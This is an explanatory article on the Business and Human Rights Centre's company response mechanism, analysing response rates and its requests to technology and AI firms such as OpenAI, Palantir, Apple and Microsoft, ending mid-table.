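# The Business and Human Rights Centre's company response mechanism and its use with technology firms

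## What is the company response mechanism and how does it work?

The company response mechanism is a procedure through which the Business and Human Rights Centre (BHRC), a non-profit organisation headquartered in London, invites companies to respond to public allegations of human rights abuse. The Centre has run it since 2005. The allegations may come from campaign groups, trade unions or newspapers. The Centre publishes each allegation with the company's response, or with a note that the company did not respond. It sends these invitations to mining companies, banks, clothing brands and technology firms, including developers of artificial intelligence. The Centre cannot compel a reply, and it does not rule on whether an allegation is true.

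The organisation marked its twentieth anniversary in 2022 (*Annual impact report 2021/22*, 2022). Until 2 December 2025 it was called the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Business and Human Rights Centre (2025) said it changed its name because it wanted a simpler one that better described its work. The registered charity keeps the old name, according to the Centre's *Contact us* page. More than 80 people around the world work for the Centre, according to its *Trustees Annual Report and Statutory Accounts* (2025). They collect both favourable and critical reports on how companies treat people, and publish them in eleven languages. The Centre says in its profile on the recruitment site CharityJob (*Business and Human Rights Resource Centre*) that it refuses donations from companies, company foundations and senior executives. The European Union and a German ministry have, however,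 supported particular projects.

The Centre's invitation to respond has no legal force. The argument that a company should respond anyway rests on the UN Guiding Principles, 31 non-binding principles on business and human rights that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under them, every company has a responsibility to respect human rights, which it meets through human rights due diligence: identifying the harm its business does or could do to people, acting to prevent it, and accounting for the result. Principle 18 calls for meaningful consultation with the groups a company might affect and with other stakeholders. In *Company Responses to Human Rights Reports*, Menno Kamminga, an international lawyer and former member of the Centre's board, argued from this principle that a company that ignores a critical report forwarded by the Centre has failed at perhaps the most basic part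 of due diligence.

The reasoning has a gap, because a company could leave the Centre's letter unanswered and still talk at length to the workers or villagers concerned, who are the people Principle 18 is about. The argument is strongest where a company has answered nobody, and the Centre tries to limit its invitations to such cases.

### From allegation to published record

The process starts when the Centre's regional researchers pick up public allegations from communities, civil society groups and the media. There were sixteen of these researchers in 2016, when *Help us enhance our Company Response Mechanism* described the procedure. They check whether the company has already replied elsewhere. The Centre does not invite a response if the company has done so or, Kamminga adds, if the report makes no serious allegation against a specific company. One report can lead to many invitations.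 In 2012, the campaign group Global Witness criticised eleven electronics and car companies over their ties to a business lobby that opposed rules on conflict minerals. The Centre asked the companies to respond, and seven did.

The Centre sends the invitation to company headquarters. It aims to do so in consultation with the community or group that made the allegation, and to keep them informed afterwards. Neither its 2016 account nor its current description of the procedure, *Company Response Mechanism*, gives a standard deadline, and the time allowed seems to vary. When a coalition of NGOs published a report on twenty companies in mid-February 2016, the Centre spent up to seven weeks gathering replies and had fifteen by early April. Staff follow up with companies that do not reply. Kamminga described messages and telephone calls to officials at different levels of a company, and concluded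 that silence must be deliberate.

If a company responds, the Centre posts the response beside the allegation and links to both in its Weekly Update, a newsletter that went to over 16,000 journalists, advocates, officials and business people in 2016. In an older version of its *Company Response Mechanism* page, the Centre promised to publish companies' comments "in full", but the current version omits those words. If the company does not reply, the Centre publishes a dated entry saying so, called a non-response. It asks anyone who knows of a statement it has missed to get in touch, so a non-response can be corrected.

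The people who made the allegation may then send a rejoinder, and the Centre may ask the company to respond to it. The Centre also records a failure to respond at this stage, as in *Harita did not respond to the rejoinder*. The exchange usually ends there, but the Centre occasionally goes further. After a Russian court sentenced an indigenous leader who had opposed a mine planned by the company Petropavlovsk, two companies ignored the Centre's invitations to respond. The Centre helped villagers take the case to a UN human rights expert and wrote to Petropavlovsk's public investors. Two investors replied, and one promised to raise the matter with clients who held shares.

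The Centre does not investigate who is right. HuffPost's *The Alchemy of Business and Human Rights (Part IV)*, a contributor's post from 2016, described the case of Kabir Steel, a company in Bangladesh. A newspaper had reported that bullets fired by the company's guards injured seven protesting workers, and had quoted a hospital doctor on the injuries. The company replied that its guards carried guns that fire only blanks. The Centre published both versions and took no further action. It also sets no standard for responses. India's National Hydroelectric Power Corporation once answered a long list of community demands with "Everything is resolved. Work resumed.", and the Centre listed this among the week's company responses. The Centre says it also counts public relations statements that never address the allegation and replies that attack the accuser. Critics have objected to this openness,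 but it does not come from indifference. The Centre's executive director, Phil Bloomer, told the HuffPost contributor that "We are not 'neutral'" and called the Centre a human rights institution.

### NXP Semiconductors in the Philippines, 2014

A dispute at an electronics factory shows the full sequence. On 5 May 2014 the Dutch chipmaker NXP Semiconductors dismissed 24 union officers at its plant in Cabuyao, south of Manila, during negotiations over a new collective agreement. Workers had stayed away on four public holidays in April and May, which NXP called an illegal strike and the union called a refusal to work overtime. IndustriALL, the global union federation the union belonged to, publicised the dismissals two days later. In July it linked them to the upcoming launch of the iPhone 6, for which NXP was reportedly supplying components. The Centre recorded what followed, entry by entry,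 in *NXP Semiconductors, a supplier to Apple, accused of anti-trade union activities* (2014).

In early August the Centre contacted NXP Semiconductors and Apple. NXP replied on 10 August. It confirmed that it had dismissed the union leaders but denied any wrongdoing. It wrote that Philippine law allowed companies to require work on holidays, that this was standard practice among large manufacturers, and that the union had sanctioned vandalism and blocked company buses. Apple did not reply, and on 13 August the Centre posted the entry "Apple did not respond". That day's Weekly Update carried IndustriALL's allegation and NXP's reply.

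In *Rejoinder from IndustriALL to NXP's response re union busting in Philippines*, IndustriALL's general secretary, Jyrki Raina (2014), pointed out that hundreds of workers had stayed home on the holidays, but NXP had dismissed only the union leaders among them. NXP's first answer had not addressed this, so the Centre put it to the company. In *NXP response to Union rejoinder* (2014), NXP stood by its earlier statement and noted that the case was before the National Labor Relations Commission, but did not explain why it had dismissed only the leaders. The Centre circulated the rejoinder and NXP's second answer together on 3 September.

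The two sides reached a settlement on 26 September. Twelve of the officers got their jobs back and twelve took separation packages, according to IndustriALL's *Global campaign defeats union-busting attack at NXP* (2014). Wages were to rise by 12.25 per cent over three years, and some contract workers would become regular staff. IndustriALL presented the settlement as a victory. Marya Salamat (2014), reporting for the Philippine news site Bulatlat, put more weight on the twelve who remained out of work after leading the negotiations.

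It is hard to say how much the Centre's exchange contributed to the settlement. The HuffPost contributor thought it had pushed the parties to consider each other's views more carefully, but NXP's second answer repeats its first and shows little sign of this. There was also heavy pressure from elsewhere. IndustriALL listed work with "the business and human rights community" as one of many efforts, which included pickets at the plant, more than 150,000 petitions to Apple, demonstrations at Apple shops in Los Angeles and Chicago, and approaches to unions at NXP's main customers. The exchange did produce a public statement of NXP's legal position, but the company later retreated from that position, conceding that work on public holidays "is always voluntary".

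A non-response means that a company sent the Centre no answer, though it may be dealing with the complaint elsewhere. The Centre had listed Apple as not responding, for example, but IndustriALL, one of the company's critics, wrote on 28 August that Apple had opened an initial dialogue with it.

### Company pages, dashboards and surveys

The Centre also adds each exchange to its page on the company, which shows the company's response rate, or the share of invitations it has answered. *Technology company dashboards* (2025) describes the fuller pages, called dashboards, that the Centre has built for 121 technology companies. A dashboard brings together financial information, lawsuits over alleged abuses, the allegations the Centre has collected and the rights issues that come up most often. It also gives the company's place, if it has one, in outside rankings such as Ranking Digital Rights,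 which assesses technology firms on privacy and free expression. The Centre's page for Microsoft, for example, lists the company's transparency report, human rights policy and code of conduct alongside the stories on which the Centre sought a response.

The Centre presents a company's response rate as a sign of its openness to engaging with critics, but warns that the rate is "not a reflection of a company's actual conduct" and that the quality of answers varies. Kamminga (2015) similarly argued in *Company Responses to Human Rights Reports as an Indicator of Compliance* that a single refusal to answer does not prove abuse, though repeated refusals are a reason to look at the company more closely.

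The Centre also "invites" companies to take part in surveys, which are separate from the mechanism but easily mistaken for it. In November 2014 it began asking more than 100 foreign companies that were investing in Myanmar, or planning to, where they operated, which communities they would affect, and what policies they had on matters such as land, forced labour and privacy. According to the Centre's *Myanmar Foreign Investment Tracking Project FAQ* (2014), it chose the companies because of these actual or possible investments, and nobody had to have accused them of anything. Similarly, in May 2020 it surveyed 35 fashion brands about their treatment of suppliers during the pandemic, and 26 replied. The Centre names companies that ignore either a survey or an invitation, but ignoring a survey is less significant because the company has only declined to describe its policies, rather than left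 a particular accusation without its own account alongside. The Centre's *Accusations and actions*, a review of ten years of invitations to technology firms, also links to a survey of 104 technology companies, and figures from the two should not be combined into a single response rate.

### What the running total counts

The Centre's page about the mechanism displays a running total labelled "Total Company Responses tracked in the portal", which stood at 13,526 in November 2026. Despite the label, this is almost certainly a count of invitations to respond, whether or not the company replied.

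The Centre's total of 13,526 appears to count requests for a response, including those that companies did not answer. The best evidence is the Japanese version of the page, *企業回答メカニズム*, where the label beside the total translates as "response requests to companies". The Centre uses the same phrase to head a list in *Companies respond to Defending rights and realising just economies* that includes both companies that answered and companies that did not. In English, the Centre also files non-responses under the heading "Company Response", as with the entry *Microsoft did not respond to the allegations over its complicity*, which follows an invitation of April 2025. The Centre's *Annual impact report 2020/21* likewise counts 116 uses of the mechanism in cases about human rights defenders, made up of 75 responses and 41 non-responses. Quoting 13,526 as the number of answers would therefore greatly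 overstate how often companies respond, since the Centre puts the average response rate at 43 per cent.

The total on the page has risen over time, from 11,114 in the Japanese copy of April 2025 to 12,815 in June 2026 and 12,965 in July 2026. A copy with a storage date of December 2025 gives only 9,326, but its text must be older than that date, because it uses the organisation's former name and its total is lower than the one shown eight months earlier.

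The total number of invitations has also risen much faster recently. Kamminga counted 1,877 invitations between 2005 and January 2014, fewer than 20 a month. From June to November 2026 the total grew by 711, or about 140 a month. Kamminga's view that silence is always deliberate depended on staff pursuing each company by message and telephone, which is harder to assume at seven times the volume.

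## How often do technology companies reply, and what does the rate measure?

Technology companies answered about 70 per cent of the Centre's invitations up to 2014, fewer than half between 2013 and 2023, and 40 per cent in 2023 alone. The Centre takes this as a sign that the sector is becoming less open. That may be right, but the Centre also sent many more invitations in the later years, to a wider range of companies, which can lower a response rate on its own.

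The Centre does not judge the allegations or grade the answers. A one-line dismissal therefore raises a company's response rate as much as a point-by-point rebuttal, and ignoring an allegation lowers the rate by the same amount whether or not the allegation is true.

### The figures since 2005

An early, undated submission by the Centre to the UN Working Group on Business & Human Rights gave a response rate of 74 per cent for more than 800 invitations. Kamminga made the first systematic count, using the Centre's public spreadsheet of every invitation from 2005 to January 2014 to calculate rates by industry, home country and company. Companies had sent 1,317 responses to 1,877 invitations, or 70 per cent, and the rate barely changed over the nine years. Kamminga re-sorted the companies into industries using the categories of a 2008 UN study, but did not recheck the Centre's entries.

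Information technology companies replied 68 per cent of the time, which was close to the average. Food and drink companies had the highest rate, at 86 per cent. Technology companies accounted for 5 per cent of the reports the Centre had passed on by 2008, and 16 per cent of those it had passed on by 2014. The reports about technology companies tended to concern working conditions at electronics suppliers, or help that companies gave governments to restrict the internet.

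The Centre's own early briefing on the sector gave much the same rate. According to Sustainable Brands' *Tech Firms Face Increasing Expectations to Respect Human Rights*, the Centre had approached technology companies more than 220 times since 2005, and they had replied 70 per cent of the time. About a third of the approaches concerned China, and nearly a quarter the Middle East and North Africa. Kamminga's 16 per cent is about 300 invitations, so the two counts probably use different definitions of the sector.

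The main source for later years is *Accusations and actions*, an analysis by Danny Rayman, the Centre's technology researcher. It covers January 2013 to December 2023 (eleven years, though the Centre calls it a decade). The Centre sent over 700 invitations to over 300 technology companies in that time and received answers to 48 per cent, a rate it describes as notably lower than those for clothing, natural resources and food. The yearly rate fell from 57 per cent in 2018 to 40 per cent in 2023. In a separate article (*In focus*, 2024), Rayman counted 161 invitations to technology companies in the previous year alone.

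An older version of the Centre's page on the mechanism gave an "all time, global response rate" of 59 per cent across all sectors, compared with 43 per cent on the current page.

| Source | Period | Companies | Invitations | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre's UN submission | From 2005, end date not given | All sectors | Over 800 | 74% |
| Kamminga | 2005 to January 2014 | All sectors | 1,877 | 70% |
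| Kamminga | 2005 to January 2014 | Information technology | About 300 | 68% |
| Centre's early briefing, via Sustainable Brands | 2005 to about 2013 | Technology | Over 220 | 70% |
| *Accusations and actions* | 2013 to 2023 | Technology | Over 700 | 48% |
| *Accusations and actions* | 2018 | Technology | Not given | 57% |
| *Accusations and actions* | 2023 | Technology | About 161, from Rayman | 40% |
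| Centre's page, older version | "All time", undated | All sectors | Not given | 59% |
| Centre's page, current version | Not given | All sectors | Not given | 43% |

The current page no longer uses the words "all time", so the 43 per cent may cover a shorter period. It could also be an average of the companies' individual rates, in which a company invited once would count as much as one invited forty times. Technology companies' 40 per cent in 2023 is not far below 43, but these uncertainties make it hard to tell whether they still reply less often than other companies.

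The Centre's technology dashboards, updated in March 2025, do not include a newer rate for the sector, and later results are scattered. *Tech companies respond to allegations of gender-based harm*, for example, records replies to a report that the Centre published with the World Benchmarking Alliance in July 2025. The two organisations asked eleven technology companies to respond before publication, and only Foxconn and Samsung did. That is a poor result, but it concerns a single report and eleven very large firms.

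In 2016 the HuffPost contributor Aaron Marr Page wrote, without giving a source, that more than 86 per cent of invited companies "now" respond. That cannot be true of the whole period since 2005. In May 2016 the Centre said it had approached companies over 2,800 times since 2005, and 86 per cent of 2,800 is about 2,410 answers. Kamminga had counted 1,317 answers by January 2014, so about 1,090 more would have had to come from only about 920 later invitations. Page may have meant only recent invitations, which is arithmetically possible. But the rate would have had to jump after nine steady years, and the Centre was still citing Kamminga's 70 per cent on the same web page as its link to his post.

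### Which companies the Centre asks most

Between 2013 and 2023 the Centre sent the most invitations to Meta (43), followed by Amazon (24), Google (19), X (18), Samsung Electronics (16), Uber (14), Apple and Siemens (13 each), Microsoft (12) and Telegram (11). These ten companies received 183 invitations, a quarter of the total, so the total was about 730. The ranking is a poor guide to which companies do the most harm because, as Kamminga pointed out, campaigners and journalists write more about companies that are large and visible or easy to find information about.

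Apple and Telegram answered no invitations in those eleven years. Kamminga found that Apple had answered four of 12 invitations (33 per cent), so if both counts are right, all four answers date from before 2013. Kamminga was puzzled that such a famous consumer brand would ignore its critics, and wondered whether Apple thought its brand too strong for bad publicity to hurt sales. The Centre has recorded more non-responses from Apple since, including one in October 2024 about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Gaza and another in June 2025 about Filipino workers in Apple's Taiwanese supply chain.

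Huawei also had a rate of 33 per cent in Kamminga's study, but it had received only three invitations and answered one. A second answer would have doubled its rate to 67 per cent. Even with a dozen invitations, chance can shift the rate considerably. Foxconn's rate of 77 per cent (ten answers out of 13) was slightly higher than Microsoft's 75 per cent (nine out of 12), but it would have dropped to 69 per cent if Foxconn had ignored one more invitation.

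A company that decided whether to respond by tossing a coin would ignore three invitations in a row one time in eight, so three non-responses are weak evidence of a policy. It would ignore 13 in a row about one time in 8,000. Apple's record is therefore very unlikely to be chance, and looks like a policy of not responding to the Centre.

Most technology companies have received far fewer invitations to respond than Apple. Outside the ten most-invited firms, at least about 290 companies shared roughly 550 invitations, fewer than two each on average. A company with one invitation can only score 0 or 100 per cent, so a response rate is hard to interpret without the number of invitations it is based on. The Centre's page for OpenAI, for instance, shows a response rate of 15 per cent with no count of invitations beside it.

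### Do policies and memberships make companies respond?

The Centre also compared technology companies by their published policies and by their membership of two voluntary initiatives. Members of the UN Global Compact commit to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The Global Network Initiative brings companies and other groups together to work on privacy and free expression.

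| Technology companies, 2013 to 2023 | Response rate |
|---|---|
| With a human rights policy | 62% |
| With a transparency report | 54% |
| With a business code of conduct | 44% |
| With none of these | 36% |
| In the UN Global Compact (280 invitations) | 65% |
| In the Global Network Initiative (113 invitations) | 60% |
| In neither initiative | 37% |

The Centre concludes that it is critically important for technology companies to adopt such policies and commitments. There may be good reasons to adopt them, but these figures do not show that they make a company more likely to respond. A company that employs human rights staff will probably have a human rights policy, because the staff write one, and will also have somebody to answer the Centre's letter. If that explains the figures, publishing a policy without hiring staff would not make a company more likely to respond.

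Membership of the Global Compact has a similar problem, because companies choose to join. Kamminga found that, across all industries, participants answered 88 per cent of 386 invitations, which implies a rate of about 66 per cent for other companies. Huawei was a participant. It seems more likely that companies already willing to talk to critics sign up than that membership makes companies reply. None of the Compact's principles specifically requires companies to answer civil society reports, and Kamminga found that the Compact had removed only two companies for refusing to engage with complaints under its own procedure.

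Some of the apparent effect of a human rights policy on response rates could be due to where companies are based. Of the 121 technology companies that Rayman reviewed, 49 had their headquarters in the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Only 22 per cent of those 49 had a human rights policy, compared with about half of the other 72, as calculated from Rayman's totals. Kamminga had found that response rates also differed widely by home country: 90 per cent for Dutch companies, 72 per cent for American, 41 per cent for Indian and 40 per cent for Chinese.

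Companies with a code of conduct answered 44 per cent of invitations, below the sector's overall 48 per cent. If both figures cover the same set of companies, those without a code must have answered more than 48 per cent. Having a code is unlikely to make a company less responsive. More likely, the companies with codes differ in other ways, or the Centre calculated the policy rates for a smaller group of firms. Either explanation is a reason for caution about the 62 per cent figure too.

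### Is the sector becoming less responsive?

The Centre acknowledges that it expanded its outreach in the five years when the response rate fell from 57 to 40 per cent. It says the fall is a material concern even allowing for this, but it does not publish a calculation that adjusts for the expansion. Without one, readers cannot tell how much of the fall came from a change in which companies were contacted. Suppose that famous companies always answer 60 per cent of invitations and obscure companies always answer 30 per cent. If the Centre sends a larger share of its invitations to obscure companies, the overall rate will fall even though neither group has become less likely to reply.

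| | Invitations to famous companies | Invitations to obscure companies | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 90 | 10 | 54 + 3 = 57 | 57% |
| Fifth year | 50 | 100 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 40% |

No company has changed its behaviour, and the Centre receives slightly more answers than before, but the rate has fallen by 17 points.

The real figures partly follow this pattern. If the 161 invitations that Rayman counted correspond to 2023, the other ten years averaged about 57 invitations each. At a 40 per cent response rate, companies would have sent about 64 answers in 2023, more than the average number of invitations in earlier years. The Centre was also widening its coverage at the time. Rayman's update added 40 companies to the dashboards. They were chosen for their operations in the Global South, and 18 of them operate in Africa.

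However, the mix of companies would have to change greatly to explain the whole fall. The gap is wide between Global Compact members, which answered 65 per cent of invitations over the period, and other technology companies, which by subtraction answered about 37 per cent. If neither group had changed its behaviour, the members' share of invitations would have had to drop from about 71 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2023. Their share over the whole period was about 38 per cent. Such a drop is possible but hard to believe, though a smaller shift would be enough between groups whose response rates differ more, such as famous and obscure companies.

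The subject of the allegations has changed too. The early invitations were often about factories in China. In the later analysis, 30 per cent concerned conflict-affected places such as Myanmar, Ukraine and Gaza. Companies answered 43 per cent of those, which implies a rate of about 50 per cent for the rest. Conflict cases could therefore explain at most seven points of the 17-point fall, and only if the Centre had sent no such invitations in 2018 and nothing else in 2023. Allegations from the Global South do not explain much either. Companies operating there answered less than 45 per cent of invitations, which Rayman called a critical finding, but the whole sector's rate in 2023 was only 40 per cent.

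The Centre writes only to companies that have not already replied, which can also push the rate down. In 2022 the digital rights group Access Now sent recommendations to 14 large platforms. According to the Centre's record of the replies, it then wrote to the eight that had not answered, and only Samsung responded. The Centre's response rate was therefore one in eight, although half of the 14 platforms had replied to either Access Now or the Centre. If technology companies have become more willing to answer campaigners directly, the Centre's rate would fall even though the companies were replying more often overall. There are no figures on how often this happens.

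Surveys are a less likely cause, although companies often ignore them. Only four of the 104 technology companies that the Centre surveyed about Gaza gave any answer, but the 2023 rate cannot include that survey, because removing its 104 requests and four answers from the rate's 161 invitations and 64 answers would leave 60 answers to 57 invitations. The Centre also seems to file survey answers separately, since it labelled Meta's reply to a 2022 survey as information provided rather than as a company response.

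Companies may have become less willing or less able to respond. For *Retreat or respect*, the Centre asked 54 leading American companies about their human rights work. Thirteen replied, and five of those said they had cut human rights staff. Such cuts could well reduce the number of responses, but the survey dates from 2026 and includes companies outside technology, so it is weak evidence about the years from 2018 to 2023.

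Some of the decline is probably real, because no single change in the Centre's invitations seems large enough to explain all of it, but how much is real is unknown. A better test would compare only the companies that the Centre invited in both 2018 and 2023. Anyone can download the Centre's records, and the spreadsheet Kamminga used listed the company, the date and whether the company responded, which is all the comparison needs.

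## What has the Centre asked AI companies and other technology firms, and who answered?

Most AI companies have not answered the Centre's requests. None of the ten chatbot makers it wrote to about Russian disinformation replied, and only four of 104 technology firms replied to its survey about the war in Gaza. But Palantir, an American data analysis company that works for armies and immigration authorities, has answered several times, and OpenAI answered a request about its video generator, Sora, in December 2025. Some of these requests were invitations to answer an allegation and others were surveys or questions about policy, but the Centre could not compel an answer to any of them.

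### Chatbots and the companies that fund them

On 11 March 2023 the Centre invited OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to respond to a warning by the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier that people could use tools like ChatGPT to manipulate democratic processes. OpenAI did not respond. The Centre's record of this, *OpenAI did not respond to concerns about ChatGPT's potential impact* (2023), is dated 12 March and the accompanying story 17 March, so the company had at most six days to reply before publication. The concern was about what other people might do with ChatGPT rather than a harm that had already happened.

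Later that year, the Centre and Amnesty International USA surveyed the ten largest venture capital funds investing in generative AI, including Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, and two start-up accelerators, Techstars and Y Combinator. Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* reported that three of the 12 firms mentioned a public commitment to responsible technology. Only one mentioned human rights explicitly, and only one said it checked for human rights problems before investing. Amnesty's announcement does not give the number of firms that replied, so the response rate cannot be calculated from it.

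The Centre followed this up in 2024 with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were by then outspending venture capital firms on AI start-ups. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had put $4 billion and $2 billion into Anthropic. The Centre asked the three companies how they applied human rights due diligence to such investments, and it also contacted the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. It gave them three weeks to reply and offered more time on request. None of the four replied, according to the Centre's *Big Tech remains silent about applying a human rights approach*. A short deadline is therefore unlikely to explain their silence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not reply even though all three had human rights policies, and technology companies with such policies answer more often on average. However, the Centre was asking about procedures and had not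 accused the four of a particular abuse.

The invitation to the chatbot makers did concern something their products had done. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, gave ten chatbots 57 prompts each to see whether they would repeat false stories from websites linked to the Russian state. Of the 570 answers, 152 contained the false story, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, 245 debunked it and 144 were refusals. The Centre invited OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Perplexity, Inflection and You.com to respond, and *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* lists all ten as non-responses. Only the combined results were published, so a reader cannot tell whether a particular company was ignoring a serious failure or had a chatbot that did well.

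### The Gaza survey and its correction

In December 2023 the Centre sent a survey to 104 technology companies that operated or provided services in Israel or the Occupied Palestinian Territory. It chose companies that had appeared in news coverage of the conflict, reports by digital rights groups or research into business involvement. The survey was about heightened human rights due diligence, the closer checks that UN guidance expects of companies in a conflict. According to the Centre's *Switched off* (2024), Ericsson, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and TikTok answered the questions in detail. Meta sent an independent due diligence report and general information about its work during the war, but did not address the questions directly. The other 100 companies did not respond.

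Ericsson, which makes mobile network equipment, gave the fullest answer. It had looked into reports of network failures in Gaza and concluded that its operations had not caused them. It was supplying spare parts to operators in Israel and the Palestinian territory. It was also the only company to respond to a question about scaling down or leaving. HPE was the only one with a human rights policy that called for enhanced checks in conflict areas. TikTok was the only one to acknowledge international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. It reported removing more than 1.5 million videos and suspending more than 46,000 livestreams in the region since 7 October 2023. No company described using its influence over customers or governments to reduce harm.

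The Centre does not usually grade the answers it receives, but here it praised Ericsson's as comprehensive and said all four companies had room to improve. It called the 4 per cent response rate unprecedented in its history and thought the silence looked like a policy choice. By comparison, 26 per cent of 72 technology companies answered a similar survey after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

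The two surveys went to different lists of companies, which could explain part of the gap. Comparing only the companies on both lists is fairer. HP Inc., Booking.com, Siemens, X and Amazon answered about Ukraine but not about Gaza, and the Centre names no company that did the reverse. Those five had already shown they could answer such questions, which makes a reluctance to discuss Gaza more plausible, though staff and priorities may also have changed between the surveys. Another eleven companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Telegram, answered neither survey.

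The Centre originally published different figures. Computer Weekly's *Tech companies operating with opacity in Israel-Palestine* reported four answers from 115 companies, or 3 per cent, against 29 per cent for Ukraine. On 16 May 2024 the Centre revised its briefing, saying it had learned of inaccuracies in its data on company contacts. The revised total has eleven fewer companies. The Centre did not say what had gone wrong with each one, but most likely it could not show that the survey had reached them. The Ukraine figure also changed, from 29 to 26 per cent, but the two percentages may not cover the same firms, because Computer Weekly described the Ukraine survey as covering more than technology companies.

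The correction hardly changes the overall result, but it matters to the eleven firms, about one in ten, that the Centre had listed as ignoring it and then removed from the list. A failure to reply is evidence about a company only if the request reached somebody who could answer it.

### Military use of AI and cloud services

In April 2025 the Centre asked six companies about their potential complicity in violations of international humanitarian law, following reports that their technology had supported Israeli military operations in Gaza. The Associated Press had reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied the military with AI and cloud services. Other reports alleged that Microsoft had given the military large-scale access to OpenAI's GPT-4 model, that Palantir provided targeting technology, and that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, might have aided the siege of a hospital.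 Only Palantir responded, according to the Centre's *Big Tech companies face allegations of war crimes complicity amid Israel's war*.

The Centre did not invite all the companies to respond at the same time. Palantir's answer is dated 21 April, but the Centre did not invite OpenAI until 29 April, according to *OpenAI did not respond to the allegations over its complicity*. The story appeared on 5 May, so OpenAI again had six days to respond.

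In its letter, Palantir (2025) responded to articles in The Cradle and The Nation. It denied any involvement in Lavender and the Gospel, two systems that the Israeli military has reportedly used to select targets, and said that both existed before its partnership with Israel's defence ministry. It also said that TITAN, a system it builds for the US Army, had no connection to its work in the region. It called the articles poorly researched, complained that neither publication had asked it for comment, and objected to the articles treating genocide as an established fact. In the rest of the letter, Palantir said it tries to prevent abuse by designing privacy protections into its products, assessing customers before starting work, reviewing new uses, and responding to concerns about how others use its software.

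These denials are specific enough to be contested with evidence. But The Nation had accused Palantir of supplying advanced targeting capabilities in general, and a denial about Lavender and the Gospel does not settle that. Palantir wrote that it was "proud to support Israeli defense and national security missions in other programs", but did not say what those programmes did. The Centre published the letter without ruling on either side's claims.

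Palantir had answered the Centre before, in 2022 about surveillance in the United States and in 2023 about generative AI in warfare. In the 2023 answer, which the Centre quoted in *The application of generative AI to warfare raises human rights concerns*, Palantir said that companies whose technology is involved in the use of force "bear a responsibility to understand and confront the relevant ethical concerns".

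Microsoft did not answer the Centre, but in a public statement on 15 May 2025 it confirmed that it provided cloud and AI services to Israel's defence ministry and denied that its tools had been used to harm civilians in Gaza. The Centre added a note about the statement to its story and kept Microsoft on the list of non-responses. There is no evidence that the Centre's invitation prompted the statement. Journalists had been investigating Microsoft's contracts for months, and employees had protested at the company's fiftieth anniversary event. Microsoft later disabled some cloud services used by an Israeli military unit after reports of mass surveillance, as the Centre noted in its briefing on pension funds and military AI, *Saving for the future or threatening the future*.

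OpenAI did not answer the Centre about military use, but it did answer Amnesty International. According to Amnesty's *Global*, a note published with the reply, OpenAI answered a May 2026 letter on the subject within a week, and Anthropic had not answered by then.

### Gendered harms, Sora videos and data centres

The Centre's July 2025 report with the World Benchmarking Alliance collected more than 200 allegations of gender-based harm from 2014 to 2024, linked to eleven technology companies. Foxconn and Samsung, both Asian electronics manufacturers, responded. The Centre listed the other nine as silent: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which are all large developers of AI, and Apple, Intel, Alibaba, X and Uber.

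On 4 December 2025 the Centre invited OpenAI to respond to a report that people were using Sora to make dehumanising videos of immigration raids in the United States, and that they could easily hide the watermark identifying the videos as AI-generated. OpenAI replied by 12 December. The Centre's *OpenAI responds to concerns* (2025) quotes the company as saying that Sora adds visible, moving watermarks and embeds data about a video's origin in downloaded files, and that OpenAI prohibits deceptive use and acts on violations. The quoted passage does not address the most concrete part of the allegation, that users can hide the watermark.

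A 2026 case produced more answers, but also an objection to the invitation itself. The Centre wrote to eight companies about how India's data centre boom affects Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. In Mumbai, the authorities had evicted residents of a mainly Dalit settlement in an area where the Hiranandani Group was reportedly expanding its data centres. Near Visakhapatnam, where Google plans a large campus, some Dalit landowners said they were under pressure to sell. Hiranandani, Meta and Amazon responded, according to the Centre's story *India*, but Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tata and Adani did not.

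Meta replied in two sentences, which the Centre published as *Meta responded to allegations*. It said that nobody had accused it of wrongdoing and that the only reference to it was a line about companies pledging billions for Indian data centres. Amazon's reply, which the Centre published in *Amazon responded to allegations*, did not raise this objection and opened with a general commitment to human rights and an acknowledgement that building cloud infrastructure raises environmental and human rights questions.

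Meta had a point, because the Centre's own practice, as Kamminga described it, was not to forward reports that made no serious allegation against a specific company. The Centre's summary of the Indian case connects Google and Hiranandani, but not OpenAI, to particular sites, so OpenAI's non-response means less than Google's.

### Investors in Palantir

On 1 May 2026 the Centre approached 14 banks, pension funds and other investors that public reports had linked to Palantir. It asked them about the company's contracts with the Israeli army and with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency responsible for deportations. The investors had not committed the alleged abuses themselves, but the Centre argued, for example in *Barclays did not respond regarding investment in Palantir*, that the UN Guiding Principles require investors to use their influence over the companies they invest in.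 The newspaper El País had put Barclays' holding at $2.2 billion.

Nine of the 14 answered, according to the Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds*. They included the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the Swiss National Bank, Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas and Legal & General. Some said they had written to Palantir, talked to it privately or voted against members of its board. The New York State Common Retirement Fund warned that companies tied to immigration enforcement could face legal, operational and reputational risks.

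Cardano, which manages pension investments, told the Centre that it was reclassifying certain companies under its sustainability rules. It had already cut its Palantir holding by 89 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, before the Centre sent its letter. At Palantir's annual meeting on 3 June, shareholders rejected two proposals for human rights reports and one on political spending. The Norwegian manager voted for two of the three proposals.

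The investors replied far more often than technology companies usually do, perhaps partly because they were asked about another company's conduct, which is easier to discuss than their own. Several also manage public money and have to explain their holdings anyway.

### Comparing the cases

| Date | Subject | Type of request | Asked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT and democracy | Invitation | 1 | 0 |
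| 2023 | Venture capital in generative AI | Survey | 12 | Not given |
| December 2023 | Technology firms and Gaza | Survey | 104 | 4 (3 in detail) |
| 2024 | Big Tech investment in generative AI | Questions on policy | 4 | 0 |
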